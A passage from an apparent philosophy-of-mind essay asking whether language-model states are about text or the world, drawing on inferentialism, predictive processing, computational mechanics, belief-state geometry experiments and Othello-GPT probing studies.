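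Each kind of state would also have its own kind of mistake. An early state is mistaken if it identifies the wrong token, and a middle state is mistaken if it misrepresents its subject. A late state contributes to a set of probabilities, so one surprising token doesn't make it wrong. A prediction that gives "all" a probability of 0.44 leaves 0.56 for other words, so researchers would have to judge such predictions over many passages.

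Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar possibility for systems that combine language models with memory, search and other tools. The components may get their contents from different histories and functions. If so, it would be a mistake to look for one target for the whole system.

### Alien content

The same 2026 blog post ends by suggesting that the contents of a model's states may be "partly or fully alien". Coelho Mollo and Millière reason that training selects states under pressures and standards of success very different from those that shaped human minds.

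The single state for floods, burst mains and leaking roofs would have an alien content. It raises the vertical problem but doesn't settle the distality problem, because a model could group passages or beliefs just as strangely. But it changes what counts as a mistake. If the state is about unwanted water of any kind, it is correct even when the reporter mistakes a burst main for the river, because there is unwanted water.

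An alien content could also combine several links in the causal chain. A flood that nobody writes about has no effect on training, so a state might be about floods that someone reports. This state would be mistaken in all three earlier cases, because there is no flood in the cases of the burst main and the lie, and no report of one when the reporter misses a real flood. A state about the text alone, the writer alone or the world alone would not be mistaken in all three.

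However, we can explain away any error by assigning a state a strange enough content. If a state can be about "a flood or a burst main", it can also be about "a flood, a burst main or tears flooding down a face", and we can keep extending the list until the state is never wrong. The causal proposal had the same problem with the cat and the crumpled paper. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a good theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify which states have content and help to predict the effects of interventions. To meet these conditions, someone who proposes an alien content has to specify it before testing new cases.

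One could test the state about unwanted water by strengthening it in passages about rivers and in passages about roofs. If this raised the probability of the same words in both, that would be evidence against the view that the state is about floods alone, but not against the text view, on which the state groups these passages because similar words follow them.

Alien contents may also be hard to find, because researchers usually train probes on labels that people chose. The Jacobian lens describes states with single vocabulary tokens, although many important concepts take several tokens to express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens describes. Some of those features might have contents that no human word fits, but the lack of a word from the lens isn't evidence that they do.

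### Meaning as inference

Inferentialists reject the choice between text and world. In the philosopher Robert Brandom's version, a sentence gets its meaning from its role in inference, which includes what it follows from and what follows from it. "The river has flooded" means what it does partly because it supports "The meadow is under water" and rules out "The riverbed is dry". The sentence doesn't need a separate link to the river to have that meaning.

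*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) argues that this theory suits language models. A model can learn to go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" without the added premise that all apples are fruit, and Brandom counts such inferences as good without that premise. He treats truth as a relation between expressions. In "What she wrote is true", the word "true" points back to what she wrote, much as a pronoun would.

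They also argue that a theory based on truth conditions would make models' language meaningless, because what counts as true for a model depends on its training data. They reject the theory because they find this result counterintuitive. That is a weak reason, since whether models' language has meaning is part of the dispute.

On an inferentialist theory, a model makes a mistake when it draws an inference that a community's norms don't allow. The training text contains plenty of bad inferences, so matching it can't be the norm. Arai and Tsugawa look for norms partly in fine-tuning on human ratings, and they propose a consensus theory of truth. On a simple consensus theory, if everyone agreed that the river had flooded when it hadn't, a model that repeated the claim would not be mistaken.

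Critics similarly complain that Brandom's theory leaves out the world. He replies by distinguishing what people take to be correct from what is correct, and he later added that the world has a conceptual structure that doesn't depend on people. These replies allow the river to determine whether the report is correct. Inferentialism is also primarily about language, and Arai and Tsugawa stay neutral about mental content. Inferentialism predicts which inferences a competent speaker will make, but not which states a probe will find inside a model.

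Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that models learn both the inferential relations between expressions and what those expressions refer to, and that what fixes reference can vary with the concept. For example, the structure of a model's internal representations may fix what colour words refer to, while the chain of speakers who passed on a person's name may fix whom it refers to.

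He uses an example to show that the causal chain isn't always enough. Two models start from different random weights, and their training text contains just one sentence about slamming a door, "Benny slams the door". One model learns to predict "door" from "slams", and the other learns to predict it from "Benny". Both have the same causal connection to the text, but only the first has learned anything about slamming.

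Søgaard's evidence for reference comes from comparing models. Researchers have matched the vectors for words in different languages closely enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without starting from one. They have also mapped the vectors of language models onto those of image models. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only relations between expressions. He adds that models perform better when their structure matches other representations more closely, so disturbing the match should cause errors.

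This is good evidence that models learn more than the habits of one language. But people who speak different languages write about many of the same things in similar ways, so their texts could have similar structures even if the vectors were only about text. The match with image models is stronger evidence because images aren't text, though vectors can share a structure with something without being about it. Søgaard claims only that there is evidence for "weak" reference, which is reference to some representation of the world. He points out that people don't generally have direct access to the world either.

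## Whether predicting a signal gives content about its cause

Like a language model, a brain has no direct access to a river. It receives patterns of activity from the eyes, ears and skin, and according to a theory called predictive processing, much of what it does is predict those patterns. Many philosophers who accept the theory think a brain comes to represent tigers and rivers by making these predictions. If predicting sensory signals can give a brain's states content about things in the world, predicting tokens might do the same for a language model's states.

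### Signals and hidden causes

Light from a tiger produces activity in the optic nerve. The brain receives only the activity, so the theory treats the tiger as a hidden cause. Wiese (2016), in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, writes the relation as

s = g(c) + ω

Here s is the sensory signal, c is the hidden cause, g is a function from causes to signals, and ω is unpredictable noise. A brain with estimates of c and g can compute g(c), its prediction of the signal. The difference between s and g(c) is the prediction error. The brain uses this error to revise its estimate of c and can also use it to revise its estimate of g. Together, the estimates form a generative model, a model of how the world produces the signals.

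An error should count for less when the signal is noisy. Suppose a brain expects a barking dog to be 10 metres away, with a variance of 4, and the sound suggests 16 metres. If the uncertainties follow bell curves, the best revision is

new estimate = old estimate + [prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)] × error

If the sound also has a variance of 4, the estimate moves halfway, to 13 metres. If traffic raises the sound's variance to 12, the estimate moves only a quarter of the way, to 11.5 metres.

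The brain makes such predictions at several levels, each predicting the activity of the one below. A low level might predict the changing outline of an animal, while a much higher one predicts that spring will follow winter. Wiese and Metzinger, in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, warn that accounts of predictive processing don't all share the same features. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's version, the brain minimises an upper limit on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a signal's probability. A language model's loss on a token is the surprisal of that token.

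The brain checks its predictions only against sensory signals, not against the objects that cause them. Both the predictions and the signals are patterns of neural activity. *Predictive coding and representationalism* (Gładziejewski, 2015) gives the example of telling a tiger from a plush toy that looks like one. If both produced exactly the same signals, a prediction that fitted one would fit the other equally well. It is therefore puzzling that perception seems to be about the tiger or the toy, and not about activity in the optic nerve.

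### Inference, maps and models

Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark, two philosophers who developed the theory, answer that the brain infers the causes of its signals. A perceptual state is then a hypothesis about what caused a signal, and it is mistaken when the signal has a different cause. According to Gładziejewski, Hohwy observed that a false hypothesis can predict well on one occasion but is less likely to do so over many. Someone who takes a tiger for a plush toy may predict what she senses well while the tiger sleeps, but not once it gets up. Kiefer (2014), in *Chapter 8*, singles out two topics from Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind*, namely misrepresentation and whether a state's causes or a description determines what the state is about.

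Judging hypotheses over the long run helps to distinguish tigers from toys, but not from the patterns of signals that tigers produce, because a hypothesis about those patterns could make the same predictions on every occasion. Calling the state a hypothesis about a distant cause assumes the content that a theory needs to explain.

Gładziejewski starts instead from how people use maps. A street map resembles a town in structure, so if one dot lies between two others, the building it stands for lies between the other two buildings. The map guides its user's actions, and it can do this when the town is out of sight, as when someone in Europe studies the streets of Tokyo. The user can also discover that the map is wrong by getting lost. Gładziejewski requires all four features (structural resemblance, guidance of action, use at a distance and detectable error) because requiring fewer would count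 too many things as representations. For example, a key works only because its structure matches the lock, but nobody thinks the key represents the lock.

He argues that a generative model has all four. Its variables are related to patterns of roaring, teeth and stripes as tigers are related to the signals they produce. The variables also affect one another over time, as tigers and people do, and the model gives common causes a higher prior probability than rare ones. Suppose a tiger and a plush toy would each produce the signal with probability 0.8, but a person in this forest is 50 times as likely to meet a tiger as a plush toy. The signal is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the brain should still consider the tiger 50 times as likely.

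Resemblance doesn't determine what a map is of, since two towns may have the same layout. Gładziejewski's appeal to action helps here. In the version of predictive processing he adopts, reducing error serves to keep the organism away from states that threaten its survival. Someone who treats a live tiger as a toy is likely to come to harm, however well the toy hypothesis fitted the first glance. The success of her actions depends on whether her model matches the tiger, which is a reason to say the model is about tigers. Shea's theory would support the same conclusion, because staying alive is the stabilised outcome.

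Some philosophers deny that predictive processing requires internal representations. *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* argues that no component of a simple predictive robot's "brain" is a representation. *A tale of two densities* holds that the generative model doesn't exist apart from the organism's adaptive behaviour. If that is right, no internal state carries the model's content, so the distality problem doesn't arise for internal states. These arguments don't automatically extend to language models, where researchers can identify and change particular internal states.

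### Content from the whole model

Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, also appeal to structural resemblance but give more weight to relations inside the model. On their view, a state is about dogs because of its place in the whole network, including the sounds it leads lower levels to predict and the settings in which it is likely to occur. They say this is closer to functional-role theories than to teleosemantics. If they are right, a model's training matters because it builds the network, not because selection fixes what each state is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière's randomly produced copy of a trained model could then have the same contents as the original.

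Kiefer and Hohwy also propose a way to measure misrepresentation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / p(h)]

Suppose a brain quickly estimates a 90% chance that the dog is out for a walk and a 10% chance that it is in its pen. An exact calculation from the brain's own generative model would give 60% and 40%. The divergence between the two is about 0.23, which measures how badly the quick estimate represents the situation by the brain's own standards. If the real chances are 20% and 80%, the generative model diverges from the world by about 0.38. The brain could reduce the first divergence to zero by matching its estimate to its model, and the second would not change.

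Only an outside observer could calculate the second number, and Kiefer and Hohwy accept that doing so would be hard in practice. They argue that the first tends to track the second because the world produces the signals that train the model. They concede that two different networks of causes could in principle produce the same distribution of signals, but think the chance is negligible in real cases. Such a case is easier to describe for text. If every report of a particular flood had been a coordinated hoax, the model could have received the same words without any flood. A hoax like this is hard to imagine for floods in general, so their argument works better there than for a single flood.

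Their account also helps with contents that lump different things together. Suppose a model uses a single "dog-or-sheep" state and expects the animals' weights to follow one bell curve. If dogs weigh about 20 kilograms and sheep about 80, the curve centres on 50, which few of the animals weigh. The model will predict better with separate states. Similarly, a language model with one state for all unwanted water would predict badly if evacuations followed floods and plumbers followed burst mains. But the pressure that separates floods from burst mains does not also separate floods from reports of floods.

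Kiefer and Hohwy hold that structural representations are primarily about possible situations. For example, people can daydream about places that don't exist and plan routes through them. On this view, a representation is about the actual surroundings in particular contexts, such as perceiving and acting. This fits the flood example, since a state about a possible flood can help a model predict both novels and news reports. But it leaves open what would connect that state to an actual river when the model reads the news.

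### What the mathematics leaves open

Wiese applies Frances Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive content. When a cash register adds 1 and 1, it enters a state for each 1 and then a state for 2. These numbers are the mathematical contents of its states. If the first 1 is the price of an apple in euros, that is a cognitive content, and the same state could stand for the price of something else.

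The mathematics limits what the states can be about. It would be wrong to say that the register doubles the first price, even though doubling gives the right total when a customer buys two items at the same price. A more detailed mathematical description rules out more interpretations. Wiese thinks most predictive-processing models are still too general to derive cognitive contents from. Much of their mathematics also appears in Rick Grush's theory of emulators, in which the brain imitates a system such as an arm and predicts the feedback from moving it. The shared equations don't determine whether a state is about an arm or a tiger.

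Egan believes that theorists assign cognitive contents to suit the explanation they want to give. Wiese stays neutral and argues that one can accept Egan's distinction without accepting this view. Other facts about the system, such as its history or its relations to its surroundings, could determine the contents that the mathematics leaves open.

A language model's output has unusually definite mathematical contents, because the model assigns a probability to every token. Wiese stresses that a brain could approximate Bayesian inference without representing probabilities, just as the formula for the dog's distance contains only distances and variances. But we can know that a model gives "evacuated" a probability of 0.2 without knowing whether an earlier state was about the river or the report.

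### Two meanings of prediction

In 2013, Michael Anderson and Anthony Chemero objected that predictive processing conflates two meanings of "prediction". A weather forecaster who predicts rain makes a claim about the weather. Neuroscientists also say that activity in one group of neurons predicts activity in another, which may require only a regular relation between the groups. Finding the second kind of prediction in a brain would not show that the brain makes the first kind.

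Kiefer and Hohwy reply that the same event can be a prediction in both senses. A signal passing down to a lower level predicts activity there, and it also has a content that depends on its place in the network. It can fail to match either the activity below or the world. But this reply relies on their theory of content, and it shows only that the two senses are compatible, not that a system that predicts its own lower-level activity must also make predictions about the world.

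In a later chapter, *Of Bayes and Bullets*, Anderson (2017) points out that Bayes' rule can adjust the parameters of a control system as well as update beliefs, and he considers it an open question which of these the brain uses it for. A heating controller, for instance, could learn how long to run the boiler without having any hypothesis about why the house is cold. He also argues that Hohwy's account leads to a view on which the mind is shut in behind its senses. He thinks Clark tries to avoid this by connecting prediction with action, but that a dilemma about perceptual content brings the problem back.

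Clark himself has become wary of describing the brain mainly as a tester of hypotheses. In *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, he calls this picture potentially misleading and emphasises that brains have two ways to make predictions match signals. Someone who expects to see her cat and gets an error can predict a computer screen instead. She can also change the signal, perhaps by turning her head until the cat comes into view. Friston calls the second method active inference.

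Giving action this role affects what the contents could be. Daniel Williams (2017), not the Williams who imagined Poland's capital moving, argues that predictive processing implies that contents are relative to the organism and serve practical success, not accuracy for its own sake. *Moderate Predictive Processing* argues that the dispute is really about what generative models represent, and that predictive processing doesn't constrain the answer enough to settle it.

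Anderson and Chemero's objection applies to language models with little change. Everyone agrees that a model predicts tokens, because its developers trained it to do so, but this shows only that its output anticipates a signal. An argument that the model also makes predictions about things in the world, such as rivers, has to appeal to the structure of its internal states, what those states do, or how training selected them.

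### From the senses to text

Much of this account also applies to text. Tokens have hidden causes, and errors in predicting the tokens change the model. But text and sensory signals differ in how the errors arise and what the system can do about them.

| | A perceiving animal | A language model in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Activity from the senses | The next token |
| Hidden causes | Tigers, toys and dogs | Writers and what they write about |
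| What errors change | The current estimate and, over time, the generative model | The weights |
| Where errors arise | At every level | At the output |
| How action affects the signal | Moving changes what the senses receive | The model's output doesn't change the training text |

The location of the errors matters to Gładziejewski's argument. He considers the suggestion that the brain contains only detectors, which fire when something in the world sets them off. The philosopher William Ramsey argues that such detectors only pass on an effect and don't represent anything. Gładziejewski replies that in predictive processing the brain generates its hypotheses from the top down, and the signal only corrects them. A language model's states depend on the incoming tokens from the first layer upward, so this reply to Ramsey's objection doesn't apply to them. A teleosemanticist could still say that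 the states have content, since Neander, for one, accepts that a toad's worm-detecting cells represent something.

Action makes a larger difference. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, argue that an organism's generative model has to capture and control how its actions change what it senses. The organism keeps testing its best models by intervening in the world, and they consider this testing essential for developing genuine understanding. They contrast such models with the passive ones of generative AI. *Shared worlds, shared minds* adds that action usually comes before sensation even in simple perception, as when an eye movement changes what a person sees. *Active inference goes to school* connects meaning with the body's needs, so that eating, for example, becomes meaningful to an organism because it helps keep its body healthy.

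A villager who doubts a newspaper report of a flood can walk to the river and look. What she sees depends on the water, not on what the reporter believed, so she can check for the flood without relying on the reporter. A language model in pre-training can't go and look, and it can't ask the reporter how she knows.

The model can, however, learn from other people's checks. The training text may include a letter from someone who read the report, went to the river and found it dry, and descriptions of what happened when engineers opened a floodgate. A passive reader of such texts learns about the results of interventions that other people chose and described. The historian of Rome can't act on the events she thinks about either, though one could reply that she developed her basic concepts by acting on other things. Moreover, Pezzulo and colleagues' claim is about understanding, and a model could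 have states about floods while understanding floods poorly.

In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit concludes that language models lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects, but otherwise fit the active-inference framework. He also gives reasons why the loop may close. Training a model to act would be one way to close it, but the content of the model's states after pre-training alone would remain in dispute.

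It also makes no difference to a language model whether the river flooded. For an animal, a bad prediction about a tiger can be fatal, which is why Gładziejewski can say that reducing error serves a further purpose. It serves no further purpose in pre-training, so his argument for distal content doesn't apply to language models. But he acknowledges that he is relying on the most ambitious version of predictive processing. On a version in which reducing error is the brain's whole function, there would be no more reason to think a brain's states are about tigers than to think a model's states are about floods. A critic who accepts that version and denies distal content to language models needs another reason to grant it to perception.

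The third difference is that other minds wrote the text. A reporter chooses words to describe a flood, whereas the light from a tiger isn't a description. This can help the model, because writers have already distinguished floods from burst mains and leaking roofs. But it also makes the model depend on writers who can lie or make mistakes.

A hierarchical model can include this intermediary. Kiefer and Hohwy describe a brain that models both a barking dog and the owner who walks it. The owner's habits help predict where the barking will come from, so the brain has one state for the dog and another for the owner. Similarly, a text predictor could have a state for each witness's belief and a separate state for the flood, linked to all of them. The flood state would raise the predicted probability that a second witness reports high water, while evidence that the first witness is a liar would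 weaken the link between her words and the flood. On a structural theory, those relations would be a reason to count the flood state as about the flood rather than anyone's belief.

On Hohwy and Clark's original answer, a text predictor has distal content if it really infers the causes of text, but they assume that the inferred states are about those causes. On Kiefer and Hohwy's answer, the predictor's states have content about possible floods if they have the right structure, but it is less clear when they are about an actual river. Under Gładziejewski's four conditions, a model in pre-training has no representations unless producing a probability counts as an action that the model's states guide. Wiese's distinction doesn't settle the question without a further theory of what determines cognitive content. On Anderson's alternative, the whole process could be control of the output, with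 no hypothesis about floods. Pezzulo and colleagues would deny that a passive predictor has genuine understanding, whatever its states are about.

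## What an ideal predictor must keep track of

A text predictor could have one state for a flood and others for what each witness believes about it. Whether it needs these separate states depends on how the flood and the beliefs affect the text. The argument from compression dealt with this question informally. Computational mechanics, which began as a study of the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives an exact answer for a perfect predictor.

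Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, sort every possible past, meaning everything that has appeared in a sequence so far, into classes. Two pasts belong to the same class if they give the same probability to every possible continuation, however long:

past₁ ~ past₂ if and only if P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂) for every future

Two pasts are predictively equivalent, and belong to the same class, if the same futures follow them with the same probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that knowing a past's class is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole past, and that every equally good predictor must distinguish between the classes. A predictor may also draw distinctions within a class, but this uses more memory without improving its predictions.

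They call the classes "causal states", but say they mean "causal" in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event follows another with a fixed probability. A causal state is a set of pasts, not a distant cause such as a river. The proofs assume that the exact probabilities are known and never change, and that only the sequence itself is available for prediction. Only the last assumption holds for a language model in pre-training.

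### Two reports of one day's weather

Suppose it rains in a town on 80% of days, and one day's weather doesn't depend on the day before. The only text is a series of daily reports, each consisting of the word "rain" or "dry". Here are three ways in which writers might produce it:

| Case | How the writers choose a word | One report a day | Two reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each looks at the weather and reports it correctly | "rain" on 80% of days | always agree |
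| B | Each independently writes "rain" 80% of the time, whatever the weather | "rain" on 80% of days | agree on 68% of days |
| C | Both copy one bulletin, which reads "rain" on 80% of days and is sometimes wrong | "rain" on 80% of days | always agree |

With one report a day, nothing in the text distinguishes A from B. Every past gives the same probabilities for future reports, so all pasts form a single class and a perfect predictor has nothing to keep track of, even in A, where every report is true.

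A second report each day changes this. In B, both writers choose "rain" on 64% of days and "dry" on 4%, so they agree on 68%. In A they always agree, and a perfect predictor has to keep track of the day's weather between the first report and the second. A predictor that ignored the first report would keep giving "rain" a probability of 0.8, and its average loss on the second report would be

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

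Loss is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. With the natural logarithms used in the earlier examples, the loss is about 0.50. Tracking the weather removes all of that loss in A but none of it in B, because the weather in B doesn't affect what anyone writes.

### Distributions over hidden states

Real writers make mistakes. Suppose each writer in A is right 90% of the time and a day can have several reports. The weather is now a hidden state of the source, and a predictor can't be certain of it. It can do no better than keep a probability distribution over the hidden states and revise it after each token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the revision as

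η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and x is the token that has just appeared. The entry in row i and column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

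Before the day's first report, η is (0.8, 0.2) for rain and dry weather. The weather stays the same all day in this example, so a report of "rain" just multiplies the first number by 0.9 and the second by 0.1. This gives (0.72, 0.02), which becomes about (0.97, 0.03) after dividing by the total, 0.74. If the next report is "dry", the distribution goes back to (0.8, 0.2).

It also ends at (0.8, 0.2) if the two reports come in the opposite order. The pasts "rain, dry" and "dry, rain" are therefore predictively equivalent, and a perfect predictor doesn't have to store which report came first. A perfect predictor needs the distribution over hidden states only up to predictive equivalence, too. If writers used the same words for drizzle and for a downpour, and the difference never affected the text in any other way, it could treat them as one state.

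Shai and colleagues call this distribution a belief state. The name refers to a set of probabilities and doesn't settle whether anything in the predictor is about the weather.

### The bulletin behind the reports

With perfect writers and two reports a day, A and C produce any given text with the same probability. Two models that started from the same weights and saw the same text would end up with the same weights, even if one was trained on A and the other on C. The hidden variable behind both reports is the weather in A and the bulletin in C. In a third possible source, the second writer copies the first, so the only variable to track is a word already in the text.

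This isn't a peculiarity of the example. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many different hidden sources can generate the same sequence probabilities.

To separate A from C, the text would have to include reports that depend on the weather by a route that bypasses the bulletin. Suppose a third writer looks out of the window. In A she always agrees with the other two. In C, 100 days might look like this:

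| | Third writer: "rain" | Third writer: "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin: "rain" | 75 days | 5 days |
| Bulletin: "dry" | 5 days | 15 days |

After two reports of "rain", a perfect predictor would now give her "rain" a probability of 75/80, or about 0.94, instead of 1. If other eyewitnesses wrote after her, the predictor would have to keep track of two variables, one for writers who copy the bulletin and one for writers who look outside.

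The table doesn't show which variable is the weather, because the counts would be the same if the first two writers had looked outside and the third had copied a faulty bulletin. Other kinds of text could distinguish the variables. River reports might record a rise after days when the eyewitnesses wrote "rain", but not after days when only the bulletin did. A newspaper might print a correction to the bulletin. One variable would then be linked to rivers and corrections in the way that rain is.

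However, a more elaborate bulletin that also dictated the eyewitness reports, river levels and corrections would produce the same text. More text can rule out any particular alternative to the weather as an explanation, but not all of them. Kiefer and Hohwy concede the same about sensory signals, so this limit is no special reason to deny that a text predictor's states are about the world.

### The geometry in small transformers

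Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep track of these distributions. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict strings from sources they had designed. Each network had four layers, and its states were vectors of 64 numbers.

One source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, "a", "b" and "c". At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then produces the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. After a single "a", an ideal predictor gives the first state a probability of 0.85, and a second "a" raises this to 0.97. If "b" comes second instead, the predictor gives the three states probabilities of about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

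Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For Mess3, the points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's final-layer states to the correct distributions, and the fractal appeared in the result, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the strings and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which distribution belonged to which string, all the points landed at the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method hadn't created the pattern by itself.

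In Mess3, the distribution over hidden states can be worked out from the probabilities of the next token, so the network might have been tracking only those probabilities. The researchers therefore used a second source, Random-Random-XOR. It produces two random binary digits, then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first is, so the first digit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third.

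A predictor that doesn't know where in the cycle a string begins can reach 36 different distributions over this source's five hidden states. The researchers compared the distances between these distributions with the distances between the network's representations of them and found an R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) of 0.95. For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. So a network trained to predict one token at a time had kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens. The researchers had to combine the states from all four layers to find these distinctions, because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

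The mathematics didn't guarantee this result. A recurrent network carries only a running summary forward, so to predict perfectly it must keep in that summary everything that will matter later. Shai and colleagues say the implication is much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. They also report that another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the XOR task without representing the distributions linearly. The linear pattern is therefore evidence about what gradient descent tends to produce.

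### Later experiments

The XOR result counts against the idea that a model's states can only be about the next word, but not against the broader view that they are about text, since the later digits are also text. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, weaken the case for linking a network's states to the source that produced its training data. A source with a single quantum bit of memory could generate the sequence they used, but no source with a finite number of ordinary hidden states could. The networks' states preserved the similarities between the quantum model's predictions with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for an approximation with ordinary hidden states.

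The experiment used ordinary symbols as tokens and ordinary programs as networks. Riechers and colleagues explain that a network receives only data, and that many different mechanisms can produce the same data. The network learns the most compact geometry that predicts the sequence, and the points in that geometry need not be probabilities of any hidden states. The weather and the bulletin are a specific case of this problem.

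Jerpelea (2026) ran an experiment closer to natural language in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Jerpelea had a Google model write ordinary-looking English and, as it wrote, pushed its states in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged on an imaginary ring, and Jerpelea kept each one for about 20 tokens on average before switching to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text. A probe on the smaller model's states identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text had been made.

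The R² for the full distribution was 0.49, so the smaller model was far from ideal. A control model trained on text in which the eight directions followed one another at random still reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the words, and Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowing which direction was likely to come next.

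The hidden variable here was a bias in the writer, not something the text described. So predictive training can favour tracking a writer's condition as well as a river's. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to interacting agents, where the distribution is over an agent's own hidden states.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six existing language models with 20,000-letter strings from 40 artificial sources, most of them newly designed. Linear probes on the models' internal states recovered the distributions over the sources' hidden states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. For two of the four families of sources, the models' internal states held clearly more information about these distributions than the next-token probabilities could explain.

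The researchers also changed the models' internal states to match a distribution other than the one the prompt supported. The models' predictions shifted towards what the new distribution implied, but inserting a random distribution didn't have this effect. Balcells and colleagues caution that the shift could come entirely from the part of the distribution that determines the next token. It is unresolved whether the rest of the distribution affects later predictions.

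The models' predictions were much less accurate than the probes suggest. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically only as accurate as a predictor that used the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and source, the states contained better information about the next token than the output reflected. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) offer one reason why networks differ from the ideal. They find that the way transformers combine information from earlier tokens makes them carry out a partial version of the ideal update and process many tokens in parallel.

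It is uncertain how much of this extends to ordinary text. Shai and colleagues used sources with at most five hidden states and three tokens, while a modern language model's vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, a full distribution would need more dimensions than a model's states have, so a model could keep only a compressed version. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar structures exist for the abstract variables of natural language. It also warns that several features can form a triangle just by covering different parts of one variable, without representing any mixture of possibilities.

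### From a useful variable to content

The distality problem would remain even if a model predicted perfectly. In A, the saving of 0.72 bits explains equally well why training would keep a state that tracks the day's weather and why it would keep one that tracks the first report, because the weather and the report always match. A variable can be useful for prediction without being what the state is about. The definition of predictive equivalence mentions only text, but, like the definition of the loss, it doesn't settle what the states are about.

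Theories of content differ on whether a model's states would be about the same thing in A and C. Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition depends on what a state carries information about through a causal process. In A the weather causes the reports directly, whereas in C it can affect them only through a fallible bulletin, so two models with identical weights and training text could have states about different things. On a theory where content depends only on the structure inside the model, their states must have the same content, and that content can't be specifically the weather or the bulletin.

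An ideal predictor would need only one variable for the flood if floods affected later text only through writers' beliefs about them, and those beliefs always matched the river. But a reporter who makes an honest mistake may keep describing a flood while the river gauge records normal levels. To predict both the reports and the gauge readings, an ideal predictor has to track the reporter's belief separately from the river's level. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model does the same.

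## Evidence from models trained on game moves, routes and programs

Nobody has a complete record of the facts and beliefs behind ordinary text, so a model's internal states are hard to check against them. Some researchers have therefore trained models on text about a small world that the researchers know completely, such as a board game, a robot on a grid or the streets of a city. They can then compare the model's states with the actual state of that world at every step.

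### The board in Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 tiles. Four discs start in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs that have changed colour several times.

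Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. (This is a different Li from the one who ran the beaker experiment.) Each token named one of the 60 tiles that players can fill, and the model was never given the board or the rules. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and the other on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

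On new games, the top prediction of the model trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training set. A model trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02%.

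They then trained probes to read from the models' states whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the tiles, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer did far better. For the model trained on random games, their error was 1.7% at the model's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights. For the model trained on championship games, their lowest error was 9.4%.

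Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted its states from the fourth layer onwards until the probe classified one tile as a different colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board. The method also reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach, which therefore could not have arisen in the training games.

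Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also work with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than "black" or "white", and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Because the players take turns, the direction for "mine" corresponds to black discs on one move and white discs on the next, so a linear probe can't use one direction to identify black discs on every move.

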